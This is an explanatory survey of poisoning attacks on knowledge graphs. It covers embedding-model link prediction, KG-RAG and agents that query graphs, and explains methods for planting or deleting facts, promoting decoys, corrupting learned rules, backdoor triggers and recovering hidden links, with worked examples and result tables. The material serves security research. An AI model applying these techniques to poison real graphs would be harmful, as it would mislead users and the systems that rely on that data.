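# Poisoning attacks on knowledge graphs and the structural information an attacker needs

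## Knowledge graphs, poisoning and what an attacker may know

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each of which links two things by a specified type of relation. A fact might link a film to its director, a drug to the disease it treats, or a function in a program to another function that it calls. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase back to at least 1972 and its present popularity to 2012, when Google announced the Google Knowledge Graph. Volunteers build some of these graphs in the open, such as Wikidata, which supplies data to Wikipedia. Amazon, LinkedIn and many other companies keep their own. Search engines, recommendation systems and voice assistants use knowledge graphs.

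In 2017, iPhone users who asked for the national anthem of Bulgaria were told it was "Despacito", a pop song, because a vandal had tampered with Bulgaria's entry in Wikidata. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting such edits, describes the case. It was a crude example of poisoning, which means changing the data that a system learns from or looks up so that it later gives wrong results. In the attacks that researchers have published since 2019, the attacker chooses false facts more carefully, which requires knowledge of the graph, the software that uses it, or what people will ask.

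### A graph of eight facts

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity). Entities are the things the graph describes, and relation types are the kinds of link that can connect them. The table shows eight triples about films. The middle column replaces each entity's name with an arbitrary identifier, and the right-hand column also omits the names of the relation types.

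| With names | Without entity names | Without any names |
|---|---|---|
| (The Godfather, directed by, Francis Ford Coppola) | (e4, directed by, e6) | (e4, r2, e6) |
| (The Godfather, starring, Marlon Brando) | (e4, starring, e1) | (e4, r3, e1) |
| (The Godfather, starring, Al Pacino) | (e4, starring, e8) | (e4, r3, e8) |
| (Apocalypse Now, directed by, Francis Ford Coppola) | (e7, directed by, e6) | (e7, r2, e6) |
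| (Apocalypse Now, starring, Marlon Brando) | (e7, starring, e1) | (e7, r3, e1) |
| (Heat, starring, Al Pacino) | (e2, starring, e8) | (e2, r3, e8) |
| (Francis Ford Coppola, born in, Detroit) | (e6, born in, e3) | (e6, r1, e3) |
| (Al Pacino, born in, New York) | (e8, born in, e5) | (e8, r1, e5) |

The schema of a graph consists of its relation types and the kinds of entity that each may connect. Here "directed by" and "starring" run from a film to a person, and "born in" runs from a person to a city. A schema stays small even when the graph holds many facts, and it is often less secret than the facts. For example, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2025), in *Ask Safely*, treat every name in a film graph as confidential but pass the graph's schema freely to an outside language model.

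Real data of this kind looks more like the middle column than the left one. Wikidata identifies Santiago de Chile as Q2887 and Eswatini as Q1050. Hogan and colleagues point out that such identifiers are not tied to any one language, and that Eswatini's did not have to change when the country gave up the name Swaziland. The readable name is an extra fact, stored as a label attached to the identifier. Removing the labels leaves the structural information: which identifiers are linked, by which types of link, how densely and along which paths.

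### What remains without names

Some structural information comes from counting links. An entity's degree is the number of its links, so e4 has degree three and e2 has degree one. Links can also be counted by type and direction. For example, e1 is the tail of two "starring" triples and of no others.

Comparing shared neighbours takes one more step. The usual measure, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of neighbours two entities share by the number of distinct neighbours they have between them. It is 2/3 for e1 (Brando) and e6 (Coppola), but only 1/4 for e1 and e8 (Pacino), so Brando looks more like the man who directed him than like a fellow actor. Relation types correct this, since e1 and e8 both have an incoming "starring" edge and e6 does not.

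A relation path is the sequence of relation types that leads from one entity to another, leaving out the entities in between. The path (directed by, born in) leads from both e7 and e4 to e3. With the names restored, it connects a film to its director's birthplace.

From all this, one can work out which entities behave as the same kind of thing. Merging the nodes that play similar parts, while keeping the links between the merged groups, produces what Hogan and colleagues call an emergent schema. For the eight facts, the groups are films, directors, actors and cities. The grouping can be more or less strict. If every member of a group must have every kind of link that the group has, then e2 drops out of the films, because the graph holds no director for it. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) uses such grouping in a method that places a new entity with the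 group it most resembles, whatever its identifier.

Even the right-hand column supports much of this. ULTRA, a model for graphs whose entities and relation types are both new to it, relies on how two relations share entities: head to head, head to tail, tail to head and tail to tail, as *QORH* (2026) summarises it. In the film graph, r2 and r3 share heads and their tails can be heads of r1, and no renaming changes that pattern.

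Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues (2026), in *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs*, measured how much such structural clues reveal. Their attacker tries to recover links that the graph's owner has removed, without changing the graph. In FB15k-237, a standard test graph with 14,541 entities, 237 relation types and 310,116 triples, they hid the genres of about 30% of the films. The attacker saw anonymous identifiers and trained a classifier on the degrees, the counts by relation type and the neighbour overlap of each pair of entities. The classifier ranked a true genre first for 74% of 563 films, with 92% for films in the most popular genres and 43% for those in the least popular. The attack failed on a relation with only 122 triples in the whole graph. Genre popularity alone may explain some of the success, since the paper compares the attack with random guessing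 but not with always naming the most common genre.

Nobody can tell from a knowledge graph's structure which real-world things its entities are, although relation names reveal what kind of thing each one is. In *Privacy-protected Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, Ning, Xu and colleagues (2025) hide entity names from a language model and have it infer a description from the relations nearby. An entity with time zones and a population, for example, is a geographic location, but this doesn't show which location it is. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot had GPT-5-mini guess the masked names in questions about films, giving it the questions and the schema but not the links. It got none right and mostly offered famous names, such as Tom Hanks and *Inception*. *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases* (2025) notes that hiding names also prevents a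 language model from using what it knows about the world, because there is no name to connect that knowledge to.

Without names, an attacker who wants to plant a false fact may not be able to tell whether a new triple is false. Anyone with the middle column could write the triple (e2, directed by, e6), which fits the schema. But the graph has no director for e2, and knowledge graphs have many gaps, so the triple might fill one correctly. With names, the attacker can tell that it is false, because e2 is *Heat*, which Michael Mann directed.

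But outside knowledge can undo the anonymity. *Social Network De-anonymization* (2017) models an attacker's prior knowledge as a small graph, which the attacker matches against the anonymous one, and notes that some attackers can do this using structure alone. Someone who knows which three films are in the table, and that only *The Godfather* has two actors listed, can identify e4 as that film, then e6 as its director, then e7 as the director's other film.

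### Three uses of a graph

The triple (Heat, directed by, Francis Ford Coppola) does its harm in different ways, depending on the software that takes it in.

Link prediction was the first use to be attacked. An embedding model gives each entity and each relation type a vector and scores how plausible a triple is from the vectors of its three parts. To complete a triple such as (Marlon Brando, born in, ?), it ranks the candidate entities by score. Two measures of its performance are MRR, the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer, and Hits@k, the share of cases in which the correct answer is among the top k. If the correct answers to three questions rank first, second and tenth, MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10)/3, or about 0.53, while Hits@1 is 1/3 and Hits@3 is 2/3. The model doesn't use the entities' names. The false triple has to be in the data before training, and it works by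 shifting the vectors of *Heat* and Coppola, which can change the scores of other triples too. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) present *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* as the first study of such attacks. They distinguish poisoning from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and feeds the finished model a doctored input.

The second use needs no training on the false fact. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) a language model answers with material fetched from an external source, and in KG-RAG that material is triples from an existing knowledge graph. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, describe two stages: a retriever picks out the part of the graph that seems relevant to the question, and the language model receives it together with the question and writes the answer. So the false triple has to pass twice. The retriever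 must select it, and the model must then believe it over whatever it learned in training. Names now count, because retrievers commonly compare the wording of the question with the wording of the triples. (In the related technique called GraphRAG, a language model first builds the graph out of documents, which gives an attacker the documents to aim at.)

An agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) can also query the graph as a database. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that query a graph of 42 million nodes describing a company's program code. A language model needs only the schema to write a query. The database returns every triple that matches the query, rather than selecting triples by similarity. If the agent asks for the director of *Heat*, the results include the planted triple, so the agent may give a wrong answer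 even if its reasoning is correct.

### Goal, means and knowledge

Attacks differ first in what the attacker wants. An untargeted attack lowers overall performance, whereas a targeted one aims at chosen facts or questions. Zhang and colleagues raise or lower the plausibility of one chosen triple. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, also consider backdoors, where every question that contains a certain pattern gets the answer the attacker chose. The pattern could, for instance, cover any question about how to counter malware that targets a given program. Questions without the pattern should still get correct answers, so that the attack goes unnoticed. When the attacker wants a particular answer, the natural measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions for which the system gives that answer.

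Attacks also differ in what the attacker may change, and how much. An attacker may add, delete or edit facts, or alter the texts from which someone else will extract them. A budget limits the number of changes. Zhang and colleagues count additions and deletions per target fact, while Zhao and colleagues allow a small fixed number of new triples per question. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues assume an attacker who can create, change and delete at will, and find that few changes are needed. Five of their six scenarios took 19 new nodes in total, and the sixth took only false properties on an existing node.

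Many studies permit insertion only. Zhao and colleagues do so because, they argue, graphs such as Wikidata require additional permissions for editing or deletion, and additions are harder to notice. They also limit the attacker to entities and relation types already in the graph. The argument from permissions is too strong for Wikidata, where in general anyone can change a statement, even without an account. The better reason is that additions seem the most likely to stay. In a collection of 4.8 million human edits to Wikidata that Trokhymovych and colleagues assembled, other editors had reverted 11% of additions, 29% of changes and 35% of removals. The collection keeps the reverted edits but only a sample of the rest, so the comparison is more informative than the percentages themselves. Differences in who made the edits also affect the comparison, since anonymous users, whose work editors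 revert more often, made 24% of the changes but 7% of the additions.

Some attackers cannot delete facts from a graph. Xi and colleagues describe security companies that add facts to their graphs from openly published threat reports. An attacker can add facts by planting a false report, but cannot remove those that came from other sources.

Attacks differ most in what the attacker knows. The table lists six kinds of knowledge, with the false triple about *Heat* as the example.

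| The attacker knows | What this adds |
|---|---|
| the links | e2 and e6 exist and have no link yet |
| the relation types | a "directed by" link from e2 to e6 would fit the schema |
| the entity names | e2 is *Heat* and e6 is Coppola, so the link is false |
| the source texts | which document to alter so that the false fact enters the graph |
| the model | how far the new link would shift a score, or whether a retriever would select it |
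| the users' questions | whether anybody will ask who directed *Heat* |

Each of these can be complete, partial or absent. Xi and colleagues give their attacker part of the target graph. The attacker uses it to build a surrogate, a stand-in for the real system on which to prepare the attack. In the attack described by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, the attacker starts by querying the real graph to learn its schema and naming conventions.

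Studies often call an attack white-box if the attacker has access to the model's internals and black-box otherwise. These labels describe only access to the model, which is one row of the table. Zhao and colleagues describe their attack as fully black-box. Their attacker sees neither the retriever nor the language model nor the correct answers, but can read the entire graph, including names, knows the question in advance, and may even prepare the attack with the same language model that the target system uses. The attacker in Xi and colleagues knows more about the model, because they know what type of embedding the target uses, but has only part of the graph and none of the users' questions.

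## Attacks on embedding models

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published the first attacks on knowledge graphs, in which they poisoned the training data of embedding models. They attacked three models, including TransE, where it is easiest to follow how a false fact shifts the vectors.

### How a false fact moves a vector

TransE dates from 2013, when Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed treating each relation as a step from one point to another. If a triple (h, r, t) is true, the head's vector plus the relation's vector should land near the tail's vector. The score is the distance by which it misses, with a minus sign:

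f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

A perfect fit scores 0 and a worse fit scores lower. Training starts from random vectors. For each fact in the graph, the software makes a corrupted copy by replacing the head or the tail with a random entity. It then adjusts the vectors until the real fact scores higher than the corrupted one by a set margin.

Training updates an entity's vector only through the triples that contain it, so the result is the same whether the entity is labelled *Heat* or e2. An attacker who works from the vectors therefore doesn't need the names, as long as they know which identifiers make up the fact they want to attack.

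This example adds Robert De Niro to the entities in the film graph of eight facts, but leaves out the true fact that he stars in *Heat*. The graph's only fact about *Heat* is then that Al Pacino stars in it. A model with two-dimensional vectors might put the relation "starring" at (2, 0), Pacino at (3, 1), De Niro at (3, 1.5) and Marlon Brando at (3, −2). To keep the arithmetic simple, the example holds these vectors fixed, ignores the corrupted copies, and assumes that training minimises the sum of squared distances. Training then places *Heat* at (1, 1), where its one fact fits exactly. Adding the vector for "starring" gives (3, 1), which is 0.5 from De Niro and 3 from Brando, so the model ranks De Niro above Brando as another star of *Heat*.

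Now the attacker adds (Heat, directed by, Francis Ford Coppola). With "directed by" at (0, 2) and Coppola at (1, −1), this fact would fit exactly if *Heat* were at (1, −3). *Heat* then has two facts that fit best at different positions, and retraining moves it halfway between them.

| | Before | After one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| *Heat* | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| *Heat* + "starring" | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
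| Score of (Heat, starring, Robert De Niro) | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Score of (Heat, starring, Marlon Brando) | −3 | −1 |

The model now prefers Brando, although the false fact mentions neither actor and has a different relation.

How far *Heat* moves depends on how many other facts it has. If nine true facts had placed it at (1, 1), the false one would move it only to (1, 0.6). De Niro's score would fall to −0.9, still well above Brando's −2.6. This is the main reason the attacks below work better on sparse graphs than on dense ones.

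### Direct and indirect attacks

In Zhang and colleagues' direct attack, the attacker changes facts that contain one of the target's entities. The attacker first calculates the direction in which a small move of an entity's vector, such as the head's, would lower the target's score fastest. This direction is opposite to the score's gradient. In the example, it is straight down, and a step of length 2 takes *Heat* from (1, 1) to (1, −1).

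The attacker then rates every candidate fact by how much better it would fit after that move than before it:

η⁺ = λ₂ f(h + ε, rⱼ, tⱼ) − λ₃ f(h, rⱼ, tⱼ)

Here ε is the desired move, rⱼ and tⱼ are the candidate's relation and tail, and the λs are weights. With both weights at 1, the false fact about Coppola scores −2 at the new position and −4 at the old one, so its benefit is 2. The triple (Heat, directed by, Robert De Niro) has a benefit of only 0.44, because it would pull *Heat* more sideways than down.

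Conversely, the best facts to delete are those that fit the entity's current embedding well but would fit badly after the move, because they keep the embedding in place. The attacker makes the highest-rated changes, up to the budget.

This is a white-box attack because it requires the scoring function and the vectors of a model trained on the clean graph. The attacker only estimates each candidate's effect and doesn't retrain the model to test it. Even so, there are too many possible additions to rate them all. In FB15k-237, a single head can combine with relation types and tails in more than three million ways, so Zhang and colleagues rate a random sample.

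The attacks shift entity vectors rather than relation vectors because far more facts constrain each relation's vector. The training data of FB15k, an earlier and larger version of FB15k-237, has an average of 359 facts per relation type and about 65 per entity. The other graph in the experiments, WN18, is drawn from WordNet, a database of English word senses, and has nearly 7,900 facts per relation type and about seven per entity.

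Someone who checks the facts about *Heat* might notice the false director. The indirect attack avoids this by changing facts about other entities, called proxies, one or more links away. If Pacino's vector moves, the position at which (Heat, starring, Al Pacino) fits best moves too, and the vector for *Heat* moves towards it. The attacker works outwards from the target and calculates how each entity on the path should move to best push the previous one in the desired direction. The method favours paths through entities with few facts. It also penalises the best-connected entity on a path separately, because its vector may hardly move, which can block the whole effect.

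The number of facts to check grows quickly as the search extends outward from a pair of entities. In FB15k, two entities appear in a combined total of about 130 facts. Including facts about their neighbours raises the total to at most about 8,000, and going one link further raises the upper limit above 483,142, the number of facts in the training data. Zhang and colleagues add that a defender who finds the suspicious facts still can't tell which prediction they were meant to damage.

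Their experiments, however, only test a distance of one link. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025), which treats the attack as a way to find the facts behind a prediction, also describes the indirect version as reaching one link out.

For the experiments, they drew 100 target facts at random from each graph's test set, made the changes for all of them at once, and retrained. The table gives TransE's MRR on the targets. The figures in brackets are for the same number of random changes.

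| Attack | FB15k: changes per target | FB15k: MRR | WN18: changes per target | WN18: MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Direct deletion | 4 | 0.19 (0.26) | 1 | 0.11 (0.36) |
| Direct addition | 8 | 0.24 (0.24) | 6 | 0.21 (0.30) |
| Indirect deletion | 20 | 0.22 (0.27) | 5 | 0.35 (0.44) |
| Indirect addition | 60 | 0.23 (0.25) | 20 | 0.32 (0.42) |

Direct deletion on WN18 had by far the largest effect. Deleting one fact per target lowered the score of TransE from 0.39 to 0.11 and that of the model RESCAL from 0.41 to 0.02. A likely reason is that WN18 stores many facts twice, once in each direction, so the reverse copy of a test fact nearly gives away the answer until the attacker deletes it.

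The indirect results are much weaker, despite larger budgets. In the simplified arithmetic of the film example, an entity with seven facts moves an eighth of the way towards the position that fits a new fact. If the target's entity is a neighbour of that one and also has seven facts, it moves only a seventh as far. The measured effects are hard to tell from noise. Random deletions around the neighbours raised TransE's MRR on WN18 from 0.39 to 0.44, and with 100 targets a change of a few hundredths in either direction means little. The indirect attack probably does some harm, but these figures don't establish how much.

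Finding the changes took under 15 seconds per target on a laptop.

### Promoting a decoy

Link prediction ranks candidate answers, so a true answer can also drop in rank when a wrong one rises. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that exploit this. The attacker picks a decoy, which is the target fact with one entity replaced by a wrong one, and adds other facts that make the decoy more plausible.

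In one example, a bank uses a graph to detect fraud, and the model correctly predicts (Karl, affiliated with, Joe the mobster). The attacker wants the model to rank the innocent Bob above Joe. Adding (Karl, affiliated with, Bob) directly wouldn't help in the standard test, because the ranking leaves out answers that are already in the data. The attacker instead uses patterns that embedding models learn from how relations occur together.

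| Pattern | Example of the pattern | What the attacker might add in favour of Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | if x is married to y, y is married to x | (Bob, affiliated with, Karl) |
| Inversion | if x owns y, y is owned by x | (Bob, has affiliate, Karl) |
| Composition | if x was born in a city and the city is in y, x was born in y | (Karl, pays into, Account 42) and (Account 42, belongs to, Bob) |

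An attacker can use the relation vectors to find patterns such as inversion and composition without knowing the relations' names. In TransE, the vectors of two inverse relations add up to roughly zero, because following one relation and then the other leads back to the starting entity. Two relations compose into a third if their vectors add up to the third relation's vector. For models that multiply vectors, the same tests use products instead of sums.

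Choosing the decoy is harder, and Bhardwaj and colleagues tried three methods. The first takes the wrong answer that the model ranks just below the right one, on the grounds that the model's prediction is least certain there. The second takes the entity whose vector points furthest away from the true entity's. The third looks for the decoy that breaks the pattern most clearly. For symmetry and inversion, it calculates a "soft truth score", b·d − b + 1, where b is the model's plausibility for the fact to add and d its plausibility for the decoy, both between 0 and 1. If b is 0.9, the score is 0.28 when d is 0.2 and 0.91 when d is 0.9. The attacker chooses the decoy with the lowest score, where adding the fact has the most room to raise the decoy's plausibility.

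Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked four models on WN18RR and FB15k-237, which are versions of WN18 and FB15k without the inverse relations. The targets were all the test facts that the clean model ranked in its top ten, which gave between 1,195 and 5,359 targets depending on the model and graph. Each target had one decoy for its head and one for its tail, so the attack added two facts per target, or four for composition. The table shows MRR on the targets for the best of the three ways of choosing decoys, next to the MRR for their own version of the 2019 direct attack.

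| Graph | Model | No attack | 2019 attack | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
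| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Symmetry was the only pattern that worked in every case, though in two of the eight rows its result, rounded to two decimal places, was no better than that of the 2019 attack. On FB15k-237, inversion and composition did about as much harm as random additions near the target.

DistMult shows why symmetry is so effective. It scores a triple by multiplying the three vectors element by element and adding up the results, so swapping head and tail doesn't change the score. (Bob, affiliated with, Karl) therefore gets the same score as the decoy, and by adding it the attacker has in effect added the decoy. ComplEx and ConvE can score the two directions differently, but Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that the scores tend to be similar.

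In TransE, the same addition works by moving an entity's embedding. In the film example, (Marlon Brando, starring, Heat) fits best when *Heat* is at (5, −2). Adding this triple moves *Heat* to (3, −0.5) and lowers De Niro's score from −0.5 to −2.8. The triple is nonsensical because it makes *Heat* a performer in Brando. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't require additions to fit the schema. A graph that rejected entities of the wrong type would block this attack for any relation that links two different types of entity.

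Two attacks improved TransE's performance on WN18RR. Composition raised its MRR from 0.36 to at least 0.53. The decoys rose, but so did the true answers, perhaps because WN18RR contains no composed relations and the additions taught TransE a generally useful pattern. Even symmetry raised the MRR, to 0.57, when the decoys were chosen by soft truth score. Inversion had little chance of working on graphs without inverse relations. On the original WN18, which has them, it was the best attack on ComplEx, lowering MRR from 0.99 to 0.84.

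### What access to the model is worth

Like Zhang and colleagues, Bhardwaj and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge of the model. A second paper by the same researchers, *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (2021), keeps that assumption but allows only one change next to each target. One of its methods uses influence functions, which estimate from the model's gradients how removing a given fact from the training data would change the parameters and therefore the target's score.

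Such access is hard to come by in practice, and it may not be worth much. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAtKGE*, compared several attacks that delete or add one fact per target, choosing as targets only facts that all four of their models ranked first. Two of these attacks use the model's internals. A third, based on the rule learner AnyBURL, uses only the graph. It learns logical rules from the links and looks for the facts on which the target's support rests. These are the MRR figures for DistMult:

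| One change per target | Random | 2019 direct attack | Influence functions | AnyBURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, WN18RR | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Addition, WN18RR | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Deletion, FB15k-237 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Addition, FB15k-237 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With a budget of one, the 2019 attack did barely better than chance, and the attacker with access only to the graph did as well as the one with access to the gradients. Against ConvE, the rule learner even did better than influence functions, leaving the model with a score of 0.22 after deletions on WN18RR, compared with 0.86 for influence functions.

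A case from WN18RR suggests why. The target was the fact that "feverish" is derivationally related to "pyrexia", and the graph also held the same fact in reverse. Deleting the reverse fact removes the model's best evidence, and finding it takes no access to the model at all. (In this instance the attacker was a language model that used the meaning of the words, but the pattern is visible without them.)

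On FB15k-237, no method had much effect with a single change, regardless of the information it used. On WN18RR, additions were consistently weaker than deletions, which matters because many real attackers can only add to the graph.

### Attacks on a graph's rules

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker is targeting particular facts. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and also removes the attacker's access to the model. The attacker can read the whole graph but doesn't know which model will be trained on it or which facts will be used to test it. The attack tries to lower the model's overall accuracy by damaging the logical rules that hold throughout the graph.

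An example is the rule that someone born in a place that lies in a country was born in that country:

born in(X, Z) ∧ located in(Z, Y) → born in(X, Y)

A program called NCRL learns such rules by sampling paths through the graph and finding the single relation that each path's sequence of relations implies. It gives each rule a confidence between 0 and 1.

For deletion, Zhao and colleagues take the 50 most confident rules for each relation type and find the facts in the graph that these rules imply, such as (Zoe Saldana, born in, USA). A model can learn a rule only from cases where both its conditions and its conclusion are present. The attacker scores each fact by pooling the confidence of the rules that imply it, then deletes the facts with the highest scores.

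Addition instead starts with the ten least confident rules for each relation type. The attacker corrupts each rule further by replacing one relation in its conditions, then adds facts that follow from the corrupted rules. For instance, if "studied in" replaces "born in" in a rule's conditions, the rule implies that people were born in the country where they studied, and the attacker adds (James Cameron, born in, USA).

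To replace a relation in a rule, Zhao and colleagues choose the relation that most often occurs at the same entities. This choice uses only structural information. In the film graph, three entities have a "directed by" link. Two of them also have a "starring" link but only one has a "born in" link, so "starring" would replace "directed by". An arbitrary replacement could create a rule that never applies, such as one that requires someone's birthplace to have a job, and so produces no facts to add. On WN18RR, additions from rules with random replacements left DistMult's MRR at about 0.40, whereas additions from rules with matched replacements lowered it to 0.24.

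The main experiments delete or add a tenth of the training facts, about 27,000 on FB15k-237 and 8,700 on WN18RR, which is far more than the targeted attacks change. The table gives Hits@10 on WN18RR, in per cent, for five of the seven models. R-GCN is a graph neural network, which builds an entity's vector from its neighbours' vectors, while RNNLogic and NCRL predict from learned rules.

| Model | No attack | Random deletion | Rule-based deletion | Random addition | Rule-based addition |
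|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 49.9 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.1 | 43.2 |
| DistMult | 52.9 | 48.3 | 44.9 | 51.6 | 47.7 |
| R-GCN | 42.5 | 38.9 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| RNNLogic | 52.5 | 46.6 | 36.3 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| NCRL | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 53.0 | 43.7 |

For TransE and DistMult, deleting a random tenth of the graph does more than half the damage that rule-based deletion does. Selecting facts by rule made even less difference on FB15k-237, where random deletion took TransE from 48.2% to 45.4% and rule-based deletion took it to 44.8%. The rules matter most against models that reason with rules themselves, such as RNNLogic. Rule-based additions hardly affected the graph neural networks on either graph, and on FB15k-237 random additions hurt R-GCN slightly more than rule-based ones did.

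Zhao and colleagues also adapted three targeted attacks, using random training facts as targets and TransE's vectors as input. On WN18RR, the two attacks that can delete facts harmed most of the models less than random deletion did. So the white-box methods lose their advantage when the attacker doesn't know which facts to target.

### Choosing facts by their scores

An attacker who can see only a model's output has an intermediate level of access. *When Confidence Turns Against You* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker sees the plausibility score the model assigns to each fact in its training data, but not the model's vectors or gradients. An online link prediction service might expose this information if it returns scores with its answers. The attack uses only the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter.

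The attacker sorts the training facts by score and divides them into ten equal groups, from least to most plausible. They choose one group, draw facts from it at random up to a limit of 2%, 4% or 6% of the training data, and replace the head, relation or tail of each with a random alternative. Memariani and colleagues repeated this for every group with eight models and five graphs, in a total of 9,792 experiments. The baseline applied the same kind of corruption to facts from anywhere in the graph.

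The most plausible facts were usually not the most damaging to corrupt. In the three denser graphs, which have between 21 and 103 facts per entity, corrupting facts in the middle-to-upper range of plausibility did the most damage, and the seventh to ninth groups often did more harm than the tenth. Memariani and colleagues suggest that a fact in the top group tends to have plenty of support from other facts, so the model can do without it. In the two sparse graphs, which have between two and three facts per entity, corrupting facts in the lower half often did the most harm. Such a fact may score badly because its entity is rare, yet be one of the few facts the model has about that entity. This pattern was less consistent across models and budgets than the one in the dense graphs.

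The table compares the relative loss of MRR from random corruption with the loss from the most damaging score group, for a budget of 6%.

| Graph | Facts per entity | Model | Random facts | Most damaging group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP (family ties) | 103 | TransH | 5.9% | 20.6% |
| UMLS (medical terms) | 48 | RotatE | 10.1% | 6.3% |
| FB15k-237 | 21 | DistMult | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| NELL-995-h100 (facts from the web) | 2.6 | ComplEx | 6.3% | 13.9% |
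| WN18RR | 2.3 | DualE | 30.9% | 44.5% |

The UMLS row is an exception. In 115 of the 120 combinations of graph, model and budget, the most damaging group did more harm than random corruption. This comparison overstates the method's advantage because the figure for the score-based attack is the most damaging of ten results, picked after seeing the test, while the baseline figure is a single result. Even if scores carried no information, the most damaging of ten noisy results would usually exceed a single one. A real attacker would have to choose the group in advance, guided mainly by the graph's density. Some of the results are plainly noisy. On WN18RR, for example, DualE lost 37.7% when the attacker corrupted 2% of the facts but only 32.4% at 4%.

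The paper's statistical tests, which compare each group with the baseline over six repetitions, provide better evidence. In the dense graphs, the significant differences were mostly in the upper groups, and corrupting facts in the lower half rarely did significantly more harm than random corruption. An attacker could therefore ignore half the facts in such a graph but would still have many to choose from.

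The attack may not need the online service. Memariani and colleagues obtained the scores from a surrogate model that they trained on the same graph, without querying a deployed system. Anyone who can read the whole graph could do the same, with or without entity names.

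## Graphs without names, and what names add

Most attacks on embedding models do not use entity names, but names might still help an attacker choose which facts to add or delete. How much they help depends on what the identifiers and links already reveal, which privacy research has measured most directly.

### Recovering a deleted relation

Bouguerra and colleagues study an attacker who tries to recover links that a graph's owner has deleted. They also give the attacker the part of the deleted relation that is already public, for instance through an earlier release. The attacker uses these known links as examples to train a classifier that separates pairs of entities the relation connects from pairs it doesn't.

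The classifier receives five numbers for each pair of entities: each entity's degree, each entity's count of links of a particular type, and the pair's Jaccard coefficient. For *Heat* and Coppola in the film graph of eight facts, the degrees are 1 and 3, the counts of "directed by" links are 0 and 2, and the Jaccard coefficient is 0. The five numbers are partly redundant, since about 80% of their variation reflects how unevenly the two entities are connected, how well connected they are overall, and how many neighbours they share.

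In the first experiment, on film genres in FB15k-237, the attacker considers all 283,831 pairs of entities linked by at least one published triple. About 3% of these pairs are genre links. The classifier ranks the pairs from most to least likely to be genre links, and the ranking is scored by average precision. This is calculated by finding the share of correct pairs from the top of the list down to each true link, then averaging those shares. If the only two true links come first and fourth, the score is (1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. A random order would score 0.030. LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, scored 0.949. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, scored 0.438, so the features seem to work best in combination.

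This experiment overstates what a real attacker could do. The training labels came from the complete graph, including the hidden links, which an attacker wouldn't have. The list also includes a film and its hidden genre only if another published triple connects them, so the test omits all other hidden links.

In the second, more realistic experiment, which produced the 74% result for film genres, the attacker first has to work out which entities are films with a hidden genre. They train TransE on the published graph and look for relations whose vectors resemble the vector for "genre". If enough of such a relation's heads are films with known genres, the attacker assumes that its other heads are films too. Those without a visible genre link become targets, and the classifier ranks the possible genres for each.

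TransE learns the relation vectors from the pattern of links alone, so renaming "genre" to r7 would not affect this attack, even though Bouguerra and colleagues call it "semantic-aware".

They tried it on three relations. The table shows what share of the entities with hidden links the attacker found, and how well the classifier ranked the answers for those it could test.

| Relation | Hidden heads found | Heads tested | Hits@1 | MRR |
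|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genre | 99% | 563 | 74.07% | 0.83 |
| Award nominee | 16% | 112 | 45.54% | 0.56 |
| Specialization of | 11% | 3 | 0% | 0.07 |

The percentages in the second column follow from the paper's coverage figures. For award nominees, the search raised the attacker's coverage from 70.0% of all heads to 74.8%, so it found 16% of the hidden heads. The Hits@1 of 45.54% applies only to the heads it found, and counting the other hidden heads as failures lowers it to about 7%. For film genres, the same correction makes almost no difference.

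Award nominees are also a harder problem because they have many more possible answers. The classifier's average precision was 648 times that of a random ordering for award nominees, but only 13 times for genres.

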